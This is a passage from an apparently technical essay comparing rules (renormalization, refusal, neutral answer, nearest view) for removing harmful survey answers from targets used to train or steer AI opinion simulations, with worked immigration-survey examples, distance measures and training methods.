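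The case for the neutral-answer rule is strongest for that kind of program, particularly when h is small and the survey already has a large "don't know" category. If "don't know" rises from 15% to 16%, hardly anyone will draw a wrong conclusion. But with h at 1%, refusals are rare too, so the neutral answer is better only where the software can't accept a refusal. On policy questions, a neutral answer usually favours the status quo, even though it upsets fewer of a public chatbot's users than a refusal does. A developer who would be embarrassed to add 12 points to "admit more" should be equally reluctant to add them to "keep the present level".

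If a program needs an answer every time, the developer can add a hidden mark to each reply that replaced an excluded one. The simulated respondent then moves on to the next question as usual, and analysts can later remove the 12% from the neutral category.

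## Moving excluded answers to the nearest acceptable view

The nearest-view rule moves each excluded answer to the most similar acceptable view, much as people who can't have their first choice often settle for something similar. In the immigration example, the 12% who favor expelling residents of one religion would count as wanting to admit nobody.

The rule is a form of imaging, which Lewis introduced in *Probabilities of conditionals and conditional probabilities* (1976). He wanted to know the probability of statements such as "if it rains, the match will stop". He worked with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. To suppose that a statement is true, we move all the probability of each world in which it is false to the most similar world in which it is true. Worlds in which it is already true keep the probability they had.

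*Imaging Uncertainty* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) repeats an example from Lewis in which three worlds each have a probability of 1/3. A statement is false only in the third world, and the second world is closest to the third. Imaging on the statement moves the third world's probability to the second, which rises to 2/3, and leaves the first at 1/3. Conditioning, the philosophers' name for what renormalization does, raises the first two worlds to 1/2 each.

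For survey answers, imaging gives each acceptable answer i the share

q(i) = p(i) + Σ p(j),

where the sum runs over the excluded answers j whose nearest acceptable answer is i.

| Answer | Survey | Renormalization | Nearest-view rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Expel residents of one religion | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| (2) Admit nobody | 8% | 9.1% | 20% |
| (3) Admit fewer | 30% | 34.1% | 30% |
| (4) Keep the present level | 28% | 31.8% | 28% |
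| (5) Admit more | 20% | 22.7% | 20% |
| (6) Open the borders | 2% | 2.3% | 2% |

"Admit nobody" is the only acceptable answer whose share changes. Rens and Meyer (2018) point out in *Imagining Probabilistic Belief Change as Imaging (Technical Report)* that imaging shifts probabilities without magnifying or shrinking any of them, so the total is still 1 and needs no rescaling.

The nearest-view rule also keeps the balance between the two sides of the debate. Exactly half of the respondents chose one of the three most restrictive answers, and half of the model's replies would still be restrictive. Renormalization would lower that share to 43%.

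Lewis assumed that every world has a single closest alternative. With Gärdenfors's general form of imaging, a developer could instead guess that two-thirds of the 12% would settle for "admit nobody" and one-third for "admit fewer". That would put those answers at 16% and 34%.

### What the neighbouring view gains

Under Lewis's version, the answer next to the excluded one receives the whole excluded share, however few people hold it. "Admit nobody" grows to 2.5 times its original share, while renormalization multiplies it by only 1.14. An acceptable answer with an original share p that receives an extra share m grows by a factor of

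1 + m/p,

which has no upper limit. If only 1% of respondents had wanted to admit nobody, the rule would raise that view to 13%. If nobody had chosen it, the model would still give it in 12% of replies, whereas renormalization leaves it at zero.

This method often moves the excluded share to the harshest acceptable view. A developer who excluded expulsion to spare immigrants a hostile reply now has a model that answers "admit nobody" 20% of the time. If the developer finds that answer too harsh and excludes it too, the whole 20% moves to "admit fewer", which then reaches 50%.

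Still, people who want to expel a religious minority probably lean towards the restrictive answers. If all of them had to choose another answer, the true share for "admit nobody" would be between 8% and 20%, though neither extreme is very likely. The nearest-view rule gives 20%, the top of that range, and renormalization gives 9.1%, close to the bottom.

Another objection is that an answer's popularity is evidence of whether people would choose it if their own answer were removed. If 30% of the public wants to admit fewer immigrants and only 1% wants to admit nobody, a total ban evidently has little appeal even among people who want less immigration. It may not appeal much to the people whose answer the developer removed, either. Imaging can't use this evidence, because the fractions it uses to divide an excluded answer's probability don't depend on the original probabilities. Leitgeb notes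 that the philosopher James Joyce criticizes this feature. But the same feature ensures that the developer gets the same result by applying the rule before or after pooling groups, and making the fractions depend on popularity would give up that advantage.

### The shortest possible move

Renormalization minimizes KL divergence from the survey, while the nearest-view rule minimizes Wasserstein distance. To see why, let d(j, i) be the distance between answers j and i, and let D(j) be the distance from an excluded answer j to its nearest acceptable answer.

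Take any distribution s that uses only acceptable answers, and any plan for turning the survey into s. The plan moves an amount m(j, i) from answer j to answer i, at the usual cost of amount times distance. All the probability of an excluded answer has to leave, and it can only go to an acceptable answer, which is at least D(j) away. Therefore

cost = Σ m(j, i) · d(j, i) ≥ Σ p(j) · D(j),

where the sum on the right runs over the excluded answers only. No plan can be cheaper than this, whatever s is.

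The nearest-view rule moves each excluded share exactly D(j) and leaves everything else in place, so the total distance moved, weighted by share, equals the sum on the right. This is the smallest possible Wasserstein distance between the original distribution and one containing only acceptable answers. Any other such distribution is further away, unless two acceptable answers are equally near an excluded one, in which case every split of its share between them gives the same distance.

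In the immigration example, 12% moves one place, so the minimum distance is 0.12. Renormalization has a distance of 0.33 because it spreads the 12% over the whole scale. If the developer also excluded "admit nobody", 12% would move two places and 8% would move one, for a total of 0.32.

KL divergence reverses the ranking, giving 0.183 for the nearest-view rule and 0.128 for renormalization. Lewis anticipated this disagreement in a passage that Eva and Hartmann quote, where he calls both methods minimal, but in different senses. Imaging involves "no gratuitous movement of probability" to dissimilar worlds, while conditioning keeps the ratios between the surviving possibilities. The two proofs quantify these two senses of minimality. The Wasserstein proof is slightly circular in the same way as the KL proof.

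### Truncated and censored data

Statisticians make a similar distinction for measurements beyond some limit. Data are truncated if those measurements are missing altogether, and censored if they are recorded as equal to the limit.

Suppose five households earn £20,000, £30,000, £40,000, £60,000 and £150,000, and a study can't report incomes above £100,000. Truncation drops the richest household, so the median income falls from £40,000 to £35,000 and the average from £60,000 to £37,500. Censoring records that household's income as £100,000, so the median stays at £40,000 and the average falls to £50,000.

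In statistical terms, renormalization truncates the distribution of opinions, while the nearest-view rule censors it. If the excluded answers are all at one end of a scale and the median answer is acceptable, censoring doesn't change the median. This is why half of the immigration replies stay restrictive.

A careful statistician, though, would record the fifth household as earning "£100,000 or more", which is true. The matching label for the 20% in the immigration target would be "admit nobody, or something harsher". A model that says only "admit nobody" in those replies drops the second half of the label, so the 12% appear to hold an opinion they never gave.

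The full label is useful in a published table because it shows readers that the category is open-ended. It works less well in a conversation, where "or something harsher" hints at the opinion the developer wanted to exclude.

### Supposing a fact or supposing a change

Renormalization and imaging also correspond to different kinds of supposition, which *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2022) illustrates with Lee Harvey Oswald, the man accused of assassinating President Kennedy. If we suppose that Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy, we conclude that somebody else did, because we know that Kennedy was shot. If we suppose that Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, we conclude that the president would have left Dallas unharmed.

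Conditioning represents the first case, where we treat the supposition as a fact we have just learned and keep the rest of our evidence. Imaging represents the second, where we imagine a small change to the world and ask what would follow.

If we pick a person at random from the immigration survey and learn that she gave an acceptable answer, she is among the 88%, and the chance that she wants to admit fewer immigrants is 34.1%. If we instead imagine that her questionnaire had not included answer 1, she may still be one of the 12% who chose it, and we have to work out what she would have ticked.

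Renormalization estimates what people with acceptable views think. The survey data are enough for this, apart from the usual sampling error. Imaging is meant to estimate what everyone would say if the excluded answer were unavailable. It has the right form for this, because it keeps all the respondents and moves only those who gave that answer, but the nearest-view rule is a guess about where they would go. Renormalization would also estimate this correctly if Luce's choice axiom held, which is unlikely for opinions on a scale.

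When everyone in a group gave an excluded answer, renormalization gives no result, but it still makes sense to ask what these people would have said otherwise. Rens, Meyer and Casini (2016), in *Revising Incompletely Specified Convex Probabilistic Belief Bases*, use imaging for a similar reason, since it still gives a result when new information contradicts everything a person believed. For such a survey group, however, that result would be entirely the developer's guess.

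Not all researchers divide the two methods this way. Rens and Meyer call it an open question whether imaging is for learning about an unchanged world, tracking a changing one, or both, and note that Lewis never said. For surveys, the division seems right to me as a matter of arithmetic, since renormalizing drops the 12% and imaging keeps them.

*About Updating* (Smets, 2013) uses an invented election to show that the right calculation depends on what people do next. A pollster asks 100 voters on Monday which of five candidates they might vote for, and two of the candidates die that night. Thirteen voters had named only candidates who died. Another 15 have only candidate C left on their lists, so C is sure to get at least those 15 votes.

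| What the 13 voters do | C's guaranteed share |
|---|---|
| Cast blank votes | 15% |
| Stay at home, so that only 87 people vote | 17.2% |
| All vote for C, the closest to the dead candidates | 28% |
| 40% vote for C, the others for C or D | 20.2% |

These rows correspond to the refusal rule, renormalization, the nearest-view rule and Gärdenfors's version with a split. Smets also considers a pollster who knows only that the 13 must vote for one of those still running. C's guaranteed share is then 15% again, and its highest possible share rises from 65% to 78%. Smets concludes that no single rule is always correct. The pollster can wait until Sunday to see how the 13 vote, but a developer who removes an opinion from a finished survey never learns which remaining opinion its holders would have chosen.

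### Deciding which view is nearest

Smets reports that most criticism of imaging targets the idea of closeness between worlds. Closeness is clearer for answers on an ordered scale. If the excluded answer is at one end, the next answer along is the nearest however large the steps are, so the developer needs to know only the order. If the excluded answer is in the middle, the developer also needs to know the size of the steps.

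But even the immigration scale mixes two questions. Most of its answers are about how many people to admit, while answer 1 is about who may stay. Someone could want to expel one religious group and still welcome many other immigrants. In their examples, Rens and colleagues measure the distance between two worlds by counting the yes-or-no facts on which they differ, and a developer could compare opinions the same way.

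| Answer | Cut immigration? | Let residents stay? | Treat religions alike? | Differences from answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Expel residents of one religion | Yes | No | No | – |
| (2) Admit nobody | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| (3) Admit fewer | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| (4) Keep the present level | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |

"Admit nobody" and "admit fewer" are now tied as the nearest view. Rens and colleagues split probability equally between ties, which would bring the two answers to 14% and 36% respectively. But the developer might add a fourth feature, whether to stop all new arrivals. If the people who chose answer 1 want to stop them, "admit nobody" becomes the nearest view, gets the whole 12% and rises to 20%. If they don't, "admit fewer" gets it and rises to 42%, while "admit nobody" stays at 8%. The survey didn't include this question, so the developer's choice of features determines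 whether the share of a harsh view more than doubles or stays the same.

An equal split is a reasonable way to handle a true tie, but otherwise even a tiny difference in distance sends everything to one answer. Rens and Meyer describe rules with weights that fall gradually with distance, including one that gives a possibility at distance d a weight of 1/(d + 1). Using these weights to divide the 12% along the original six-point scale would avoid the sudden jump, but it would raise "open the borders" from 2% to 3.4%, more than the 2.3% it gets from renormalization. That would be a strange result, because the 12% comes from people who want to expel a minority. The weights would have to fall much faster, and the developer would have to justify how fast.

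The answers to the Pew question on homosexuality have no obvious order. The closest answer to "morally unacceptable" could be "not a moral issue", because it stops short of approval, or "morally acceptable", because it also treats homosexuality as a moral question. Choosing "not a moral issue" gives that answer 99% of the Nigerian target, the same as under the neutral-answer rule. Choosing "morally acceptable" gives that answer 97%.

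The nearest acceptable view can also be on the opposite side of the question. If a developer excludes both degrees of agreement from the GlobalOpinionQA question about men as business executives, the closest remaining opinion is mild disagreement, so the method counts everyone who agreed as mildly disagreeing. The Wasserstein proof still holds, because no acceptable opinion is closer. A developer can guard against this by setting a maximum distance and using a refusal when no acceptable answer is within it.

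This method can also give different results depending on whether the developer excludes answers in stages or all at once. Imagine four opinions at positions 0, 4, 7 and 9 on a scale. If the developer first excludes the opinion at 4, its share moves to 7. If the developer later excludes the opinion at 7, that share moves to 9. But if the developer excludes both at once, the share at 4 moves to 0, because 4 is closer to 0 than to 9. The developer can avoid this problem by starting again from the original survey whenever the list of excluded answers changes. Renormalization gives the same result either way, as long as some acceptable answers remain.

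Free text is harder still, because opinions in people's own words have no agreed scale. A program could turn each reply into a list of numbers and measure the distance between lists, but replies with opposite meanings can share most of their words, as "Send them all home" and "don't send them home" do. Human judges would probably make fewer such mistakes, but they may disagree about which opinions are alike, for the same reasons they disagree about which are harmful.

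### Asking people for a second choice

The developer could avoid guessing which answers are similar by asking respondents which answer they would choose if their first one were unavailable. Similarly, in an election with ranked ballots, if a voter's favourite candidate is eliminated, the vote goes to the next candidate on that voter's list.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people answer the immigration question and 120 choose expulsion. Of those 120, 66 name "admit nobody" as their second choice, 36 name "admit fewer", 12 name "keep the present level" and 6 name "admit more".

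| Answer | Survey | Added from second choices | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2) Admit nobody | 8% | 6.6 points | 14.6% |
| (3) Admit fewer | 30% | 3.6 points | 33.6% |
| (4) Keep the present level | 28% | 1.2 points | 29.2% |
| (5) Admit more | 20% | 0.6 points | 20.6% |
| (6) Open the borders | 2% | 0 points | 2% |

This is Gärdenfors's version of imaging with measured fractions instead of assumed ones.

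The method doesn't need a very large sample. With 120 people, the estimate that 55% chose "admit nobody" has a standard error of about 4.5 points. But those 120 people are just 12% of the full sample, so the error adds only about half a point to the uncertainty of the final target.

Second choices are also most plentiful where renormalization has the fewest acceptable answers to use. In Nigeria, a follow-up question would go to nearly 1,000 people, while renormalization relies on about 40. When h is small, excluded respondents are scarce. At an h of 5%, a pollster would need 2,400 interviews to find 120 of them. However, a small h also limits the damage a wrong guess can do.

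The main drawback is that this method requires a new survey, because second choices can't be recovered from the shares published in OpinionQA. Surveying all 1,498 questions again would be expensive, but a developer could start with those that have a large h and several plausible destinations for the excluded answers. Asking every respondent for a second choice roughly doubles the number of questions. Asking only the people who gave an excluded answer is cheaper, but the developer then has to decide which answers to exclude before the interviews begin, and respondents may notice that some opinions lead to extra questions.

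A second choice may not be enough. If the developer also excludes "admit nobody", 66 of the 120 people need a third choice. Asking people to rank every answer solves this, but ranking six answers takes more effort than ticking one, and ranking twenty is probably too much to ask.

Some surveys already collect part of this information. The World Values Survey has long asked people to pick the most important of several national goals, such as maintaining order or protecting freedom of speech, and then the next most important. Researchers can use the individual responses to see how second choices depend on first ones. The format is workable, but researchers can learn little from these questions about people who give prejudiced answers.

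Australian elections offer a rough comparison. The official count shows whether voters for One Nation, a party that campaigns against immigration, ranked the conservative Coalition above or below Labor. In the 2019 and 2022 federal elections, about two-thirds put the Coalition higher. If we take the Coalition to be the closer party, a strict nearest-view rule would have predicted 100%. Rescaling the first-choice votes of the Coalition and Labor would have predicted a little over half. The actual figure was between the two predictions, closer to the rescaled one.

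This is weak evidence about harmful opinions. People vote for One Nation for many reasons, and a vote for a party isn't an answer to a question about expelling a minority. Parties also hand out recommended rankings, which may influence some voters. But the result is a reason not to assume that everyone with an extreme first choice has the neighbouring view as their second.

A follow-up question may also fail to produce an acceptable answer. Someone who considers homosexuality immoral might reject both "morally acceptable" and "not a moral issue", so the survey should include a "none of these" option. In a ranked election, a ballot with no remaining candidates drops out of the count, but a developer can keep these respondents in the target as refusals.

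## Comparing the four rules and choosing one

A developer who can't run a new survey has to choose a rule without knowing what the 12% would have said instead. The four rules give these results for the immigration question:

| Reply | Survey | Renormalization | Refusal | Neutral answer | Nearest view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Expel residents of one religion | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| (2) Admit nobody | 8% | 9.1% | 8% | 8% | 20% |
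| (3) Admit fewer | 30% | 34.1% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| (4) Keep the present level | 28% | 31.8% | 28% | 40% | 28% |
| (5) Admit more | 20% | 22.7% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| (6) Open the borders | 2% | 2.3% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |

Which of these looks most faithful to the survey depends on the measure.

| Measure | Renormalization | Refusal | Neutral answer | Nearest view |
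|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| KL divergence, altered target first | 0.128 | infinite | 0.143 | 0.183 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.33 | undefined | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Average position (survey: 3.42) | 3.75 | undefined | 3.78 | 3.54 |
| Standard deviation (survey: 1.28) | 0.98 | undefined | 0.92 | 1.08 |

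### How the distance decides the ranking

Total variation gives all four rules the same score. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes it as a special case of Wasserstein distance in which all moves count equally, however far the probability travels. Each rule moves 12% of the probability once, so each scores 0.12. No rule could score lower, because removing the harmful opinions requires moving at least that much.

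Renormalization ranks first by KL divergence, as proved earlier, and refusal ranks last. The refusal rule's score is infinite only because nobody in the survey refused. If 1% of respondents had, it would be about 0.33.

The nearest-view rule scores far better than renormalization on Wasserstein distance. The refusal rule has no score until the evaluator gives refusals a position on the scale, and it can rank first or last depending on that position. At position r, its distance is 0.12 × (r − 1), which is zero where expulsion used to be, 0.30 in the middle of the scale, and 0.60 next to "open the borders".

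The neutral-answer rule does no better than renormalization on any row. "Keep the present level" is at position 4, slightly further from expulsion than the average acceptable answer, which is at 3.75. This result is specific to the example, because if the developer excluded "open the borders" instead, the neutral answer would beat renormalization on Wasserstein distance.

The last two rows follow a suggestion in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which splits the gap between simulated and human answers into a mismatch in the average and one in the spread. Here the rules cause both mismatches. The neutral-answer rule makes the public look more open to immigration and more united than it is. The nearest-view rule does the same to a smaller degree.

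The ranking of real models can also depend on the distance measure. Grief-Albert and colleagues had two text-predicting models, Qwen3-14B Base and Olmo-3-1125-32B, emulate survey respondents. Qwen was closer to the human answers by total variation (0.263 against 0.274), but Olmo was closer by Wasserstein distance (0.443 against 0.457).

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the Wasserstein distance, scaled to run from 0 to 1, with the Jensen–Shannon distance. On the immigration question, this average is 0.153 for the nearest-view rule, 0.158 for renormalization and 0.166 for the neutral-answer rule. The nearest-view rule has the lowest score when the two distances are weighted equally, but renormalization would have the lowest if the Wasserstein distance had less than about 42% of the weight.

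*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) instead uses Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and Jensen–Shannon distance for unordered ones. This is more principled, because Wasserstein distance requires answers to have positions relative to each other. This approach would still favour the nearest-view rule on immigration and renormalization on the Pew question about homosexuality, whose answers have no obvious order. A developer could hardly justify switching rules between questions on that basis.

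*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) adds that a distance means little without a baseline. Sampling error is a natural baseline. A simple random sample of 1,000 people would typically differ from the population's distribution by about 0.026 in total variation and 0.045 in Wasserstein distance. Even the nearest-view rule produces a target much farther away than that, so sampling error alone could not plausibly explain any of the four targets.

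### When the divergence is infinite

When the survey is the first argument, KL divergence is infinite under every rule, because 12% of respondents chose expulsion and the altered targets give it zero probability. Evaluators face the same problem with models that nobody has deliberately altered. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) compares three surveys of Americans with versions simulated by Claude Opus 4.6. On 47% of the simulated questions, at least one answer received no responses, which never happened in the human surveys.

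One solution is smoothing, which replaces the zero with a small number ε and shrinks the other shares slightly so that they all still sum to one. With ε at 0.001, renormalization scores 0.46 and the nearest-view rule 0.50. With ε at one in a million, they score 1.29 and 1.33. The gap between the rules stays at 0.04, so smoothing can rank them on a single question, but the size of the score depends mostly on the evaluator's choice of ε.

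The other solution is Jensen–Shannon divergence. It stays finite because it compares the survey and the target with their average, which gives expulsion 6%, so no ratio is larger than 2. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) chose it partly for this reason in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*. The distance in the table is its square root.

Jensen–Shannon divergence isn't a neutral referee, though. It can be written as a sum of terms

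p(i) · f(q(i)/p(i)),

where f is a convex function, meaning that the average of f over several ratios is never below f of their average. For any target that uses only acceptable answers, the average of q(i)/p(i) over those answers, weighted by p(i), is 1/(1 − h). The sum is therefore smallest when all the ratios are equal, which is renormalization.

So if the models reproduce their targets exactly, a benchmark that uses Jensen–Shannon distance, as GlobalOpinionQA does, will always favor renormalization over the neutral-answer and nearest-view rules. OpinionQA's Wasserstein distance will always favor the nearest-view rule. Because the choice of benchmark practically determines which rule wins, a developer needs some other reason to choose a rule.

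### Simulating a survey for research

The most useful basis for choosing a rule is what the model is for. If it is for research, the developer should first consider removing nothing. Someone who studies prejudice needs the 12%, and a harmful opinion recorded in a data file is much less likely to hurt anyone than one expressed in a conversation.

Models already lean further towards socially acceptable answers than people do, and removal would add to that error. Chapala and colleagues had three models each answer ten questions as 5,441 simulated respondents, with profiles based on the American National Election Studies. For the nine questions where one end of the scale was more socially acceptable, they used a score from −1 to 1 to measure how much further each model leaned towards that end than people did. The three models' average scores were 0.12, 0.19 and 0.22.

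If openness to immigration is the acceptable end, excluding expulsion shifts the same score by 0.024 under the nearest-view rule, 0.066 under renormalization and 0.072 under the neutral-answer rule. Chapala and colleagues suspect that the existing lean comes from developers' efforts to suppress harmful stereotypes. Their experiment doesn't test this, and the acceptable answer was also the more left-wing one on all nine questions, so some of the lean may be political. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites earlier work that found a similar "harmlessness bias" in simulations, which performed worst on socially sensitive topics. Developers are most likely to exclude answers on those topics.

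Sometimes a developer has to remove answers anyway, perhaps because a client insists. The refusal rule is then the safest choice for most analyses, unless the program needs every respondent to choose an option.

Renormalization suits a researcher who only wants to compare acceptable answers with each other. The nearest-view rule makes more sense in a simulated referendum, where the 12% would presumably still vote, and probably for restriction. The rule's figure of 20% for a total ban is still a guess, though. The neutral-answer rule is useful for little besides keeping the software running.

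Simulated surveys may be too inaccurate for the choice of rule to matter much yet. According to Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), simulated results differed from the human results by an average of 12 points across nearly 300 questions. None of the four rules changes any answer in the immigration example by more than 12 points.

### A public assistant asked for an opinion

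The case for exclusion is much stronger when a member of the public asks an assistant what it thinks about immigration. This person sees one reply and can't tell that other users got different ones. Out of 1,000 users, about 91 would see "admit nobody" under renormalization, 80 under the refusal or neutral-answer rule, and 200 under the nearest-view rule.

That makes the nearest-view rule hard to defend here. It keeps half of all replies on the restrictive side, which may matter to a company accused of political bias, but I don't think that outweighs the extra 120 users who hear that the country should admit nobody.

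Renormalization gives everyone an answer and, with h at 12%, changes each acceptable share by only a few points. It becomes indefensible when h is very large, because the assistant would present a tiny minority's views as a country's range of opinion. The refusal rule avoids this, but it answers one user and refuses the next for no reason either could discover. A refusal isn't neutral either. Santurkar and colleagues argue that any reply to a subjective question, including a refusal, encodes an opinion. The neutral-answer rule avoids unexplained refusals but makes the assistant support the status quo more often.

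The assistant could also describe the range of acceptable opinions instead of drawing one at random. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this approach, called Overton pluralism, for giving advice. It needs no rule for the excluded share, but it risks false balance, since "open the borders" would get as much space as "admit fewer" despite having a fifteenth of the support. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. The assistant can give the original shares, which add up to 88%, and say that the other 12% gave an answer it has left out.

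### An assistant asked what people think

If the user asks what the public thinks about immigration, the assistant can report that 12% want to expel residents of one religion. It then states a fact about the survey without recommending the opinion.

Applying any of the four rules here would make the answer worse. Three of them would give false figures for the public, such as "40% want to keep the present level", and the refusal rule would withhold a figure that a journalist or a minority organization may particularly need. Reporting the actual figure also avoids the absurd results the other methods give when h is 96%, because "96% of Nigerians called it morally unacceptable" is a good answer.

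Hearing how common a hostile opinion is might make it seem respectable, so the assistant can mention that 88% chose something else. But hiding the figure would keep the people targeted by that hostility from learning how common it is.

A more serious difficulty is that the assistant may get the figures wrong. Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from Russia would answer a question about sex between unmarried adults. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9%, though about 31% of Russians chose that answer, and gave "morally acceptable" 0.5%, though 42.1% chose it. The wording probably contributed, because "someone from Russia" suggests a single typical Russian, whereas a request for percentages is about the whole distribution.

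Asking for percentages doesn't guarantee accuracy. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' test on economic questions, the best estimator, Claude Opus 4.6, differed from the human answers by 0.142 in total variation, more than the 0.12 difference that exclusion causes in the immigration example. Where a real survey exists, the assistant should look it up and give its date.

The developer also has to watch for requests that turn a report back into an opinion. The model can answer "How many people want this?" with a number, but it would have to voice the excluded answer if a user said "write what those people would say."

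### Mixed rules

Renormalization is most tolerable when h is small, and refusal is most informative when h is large, so a developer might combine them by renormalizing up to a cut-off and refusing above it.

Suppose the cut-off is 20%, and 300 of 1,000 respondents want to admit fewer immigrants. If 199 respondents gave excluded answers, renormalization raises "admit fewer" from 30% to 37.5%. If 201 did, the refusal rule leaves it at 30%, so a difference of two respondents changes the target by more than seven points. With a true h of 20%, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so chance would determine which rule applies.

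The jump also distorts comparisons between groups. In the American figures on homosexuality, with a cut-off of 40%, Democrats have an h of 20% and get renormalization, which puts "morally acceptable" at 39%. Republicans have an h of 59% and get refusals, which leave that answer at roughly 15%. The survey's own figures are about 31% and 15%, while renormalizing both groups gives 39% and 38%. The mixed rule therefore shows a wider gap between the parties than either the survey or renormalizing both groups.

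The result of a mixed rule also depends on whether the developer pools the groups before or after applying it, because where an excluded answer's share goes depends on h. In the earlier example of groups A and B, with a cut-off of 50%, X gets 57.5% if the developer pools first. If the developer applies the rule to each group first, the rule renormalizes only A, so X gets 37.8% and refusals get 35%.

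A gradual change removes the jump. Let λ rise steadily from 0 when h is 10% to 1 when h is 30%. The model refuses with probability λh and gives each acceptable answer the probability

p(i) · (1 − λh)/(1 − h).

For the immigration question, λ is 0.1, so the model refuses 1.2% of the time and "admit fewer" gets 33.7%. Small changes in h now cause small changes in the target. However, few users will understand the formula, and the refusal rate no longer equals h. I would rather use one rule for each purpose and keep the original survey shares on file, so the developer can build a different target when the purpose changes.

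### What to publish

Whichever rule the developer chooses, other people can interpret the target only if they know how it differs from the survey. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires members to report exact question wording, weighting, and any "data exclusions or replacement". It also says that members shouldn't use words such as "poll" and "survey" for data created by AI, and must explain how they generated any AI responses. The code doesn't bind model developers, but removing an answer or replacing it with a neutral one is the kind of change it requires members to report.

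For the immigration target, a minimal record might look like this:

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Excluded answers, in the survey's words | "Expel residents of one religion" |
| Excluded mass for each answer | 12% overall, with a separate figure for each group |
| Treatment of people who gave no answer | Dropped before calculating h |
| Rule | Renormalization |
| Order of pooling | Groups pooled first, then renormalized |
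| Respondents left | 880 of 1,000 |

With this record, anyone can recover the survey's original shares. The developer should list h separately for each excluded answer, because the total isn't always enough. If the nearest-view rule removed both expulsion and open borders, 12% would move to "admit nobody" and 2% to "admit more", and a reader who knew only the 14% total couldn't reverse that. If the developer renormalizes each group before pooling, readers also need each group's weight and target, because they can't recover the original shares from the combined figures alone.

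Few users will read such a record. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem by separating required disclosures from enhanced ones. The required list covers what AI did, how many humans responded, and how people checked the results. The enhanced list is for studies that others need to reproduce or audit. A developer could likewise put h and the rule next to every published figure and keep the rest of the record in a separate file.

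Publishing h for very small groups can expose individuals. If a group contains five people and its h is 100%, readers can tell that all five gave an excluded answer. The developer should merge groups of that size with others before publishing.

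## Training a model on the altered target and checking the result

If a question has a fixed list of answers, a developer may not need to train the model. A program can draw an answer from the altered target and have the model put it into words. Training becomes necessary when the model must handle questions that no survey has asked, or when its free-text replies are too varied to list. But a trained model can miss its target, and some misses look as if the developer had chosen a different rule for handling the excluded share.

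### From a formula to a model

Khalifa and colleagues separate defining the target from training the model. Their target for a yes-or-no requirement is renormalization applied to whole texts. If a(x) is the probability that the original model writes text x, and b(x) is 1 for acceptable texts and 0 for all others, the target is

p(x) = a(x) · b(x) / Z,

where Z is the probability that the original model writes something acceptable, 1 − h. The target inherits the original model's errors, though. If that model favours one acceptable view over another more than the public does, the new target will too.

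The formula can compare two finished texts, but a language model writes one token at a time and needs a probability for each token. The simplest solution is to let the original model finish its reply, discard the reply if it is on the excluded list, and try again. Like asking again after a refusal, this gives exactly the right distribution. But when h is 96%, it takes an average of 25 attempts per reply.

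Training does most of this computation in advance. The method of Khalifa and colleagues samples complete texts and raises the model's probability of writing each one, in proportion to the text's weight in the target divided by the probability of sampling it. Excluded texts have zero weight, so they get no increase. The method first samples from the original model. Once the model being trained is closer to the target than the original is, the method samples from that model instead and wastes fewer samples on excluded texts.

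A developer who has individual survey responses can edit those instead. Suppose 1,000 people answered the immigration question in their own words and 120 of them called for expulsion. The developer can delete those 120 responses and train the model to predict the other 880, which moves it toward the renormalized target. Replacing the 120 responses with refusals, with "keep the present level" or with "admit nobody" moves it toward one of the other three targets. The training procedure is the same in all four cases.

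### How training loses rare answers

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to mathematics. Its target distribution removes a model's incorrect answers and keeps the correct ones in their original ratios. The paper compares ways of training a model towards this target, and the results depend on how the training measures the distance between the model and the target.

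The two directions of KL divergence penalize the same mistake very differently. The next table shows both for models trained on the renormalized immigration target. Apart from the mistake listed, each model gives the acceptable answers in the right proportions.

| Mistake in the trained model | KL(model ‖ target) | KL(target ‖ model) |
|---|---|---|
| Never proposes open borders | 0.023 | infinite |
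| Calls for expulsion in 1% of replies | infinite | 0.010 |
| Calls for expulsion in 12% of replies, as the public does | infinite | 0.128 |

Training that minimizes KL(model ‖ target) is called mode-seeking, because it tends to concentrate on popular answers and only slightly penalizes dropping a rare one. Training that minimizes KL(target ‖ model) is called mass-covering. It strongly discourages dropping the open-borders answer, but only slightly penalizes a model that still calls for expulsion.

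To test the difference, Kruszewski and colleagues used Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that could already write Lean proofs. They took 10,000 solvable problems, kept 200 for testing and trained on the rest. A setting called α moves the training objective from KL(target ‖ model) at 0 to KL(model ‖ target) at 1. For comparison, they used GRPO, a popular method that rewards a model for correct answers.

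| Training | Correct on a single attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α = 0.999 (mode-seeking) | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.25 (close to mass-covering) | 62.0% | 88.5% |

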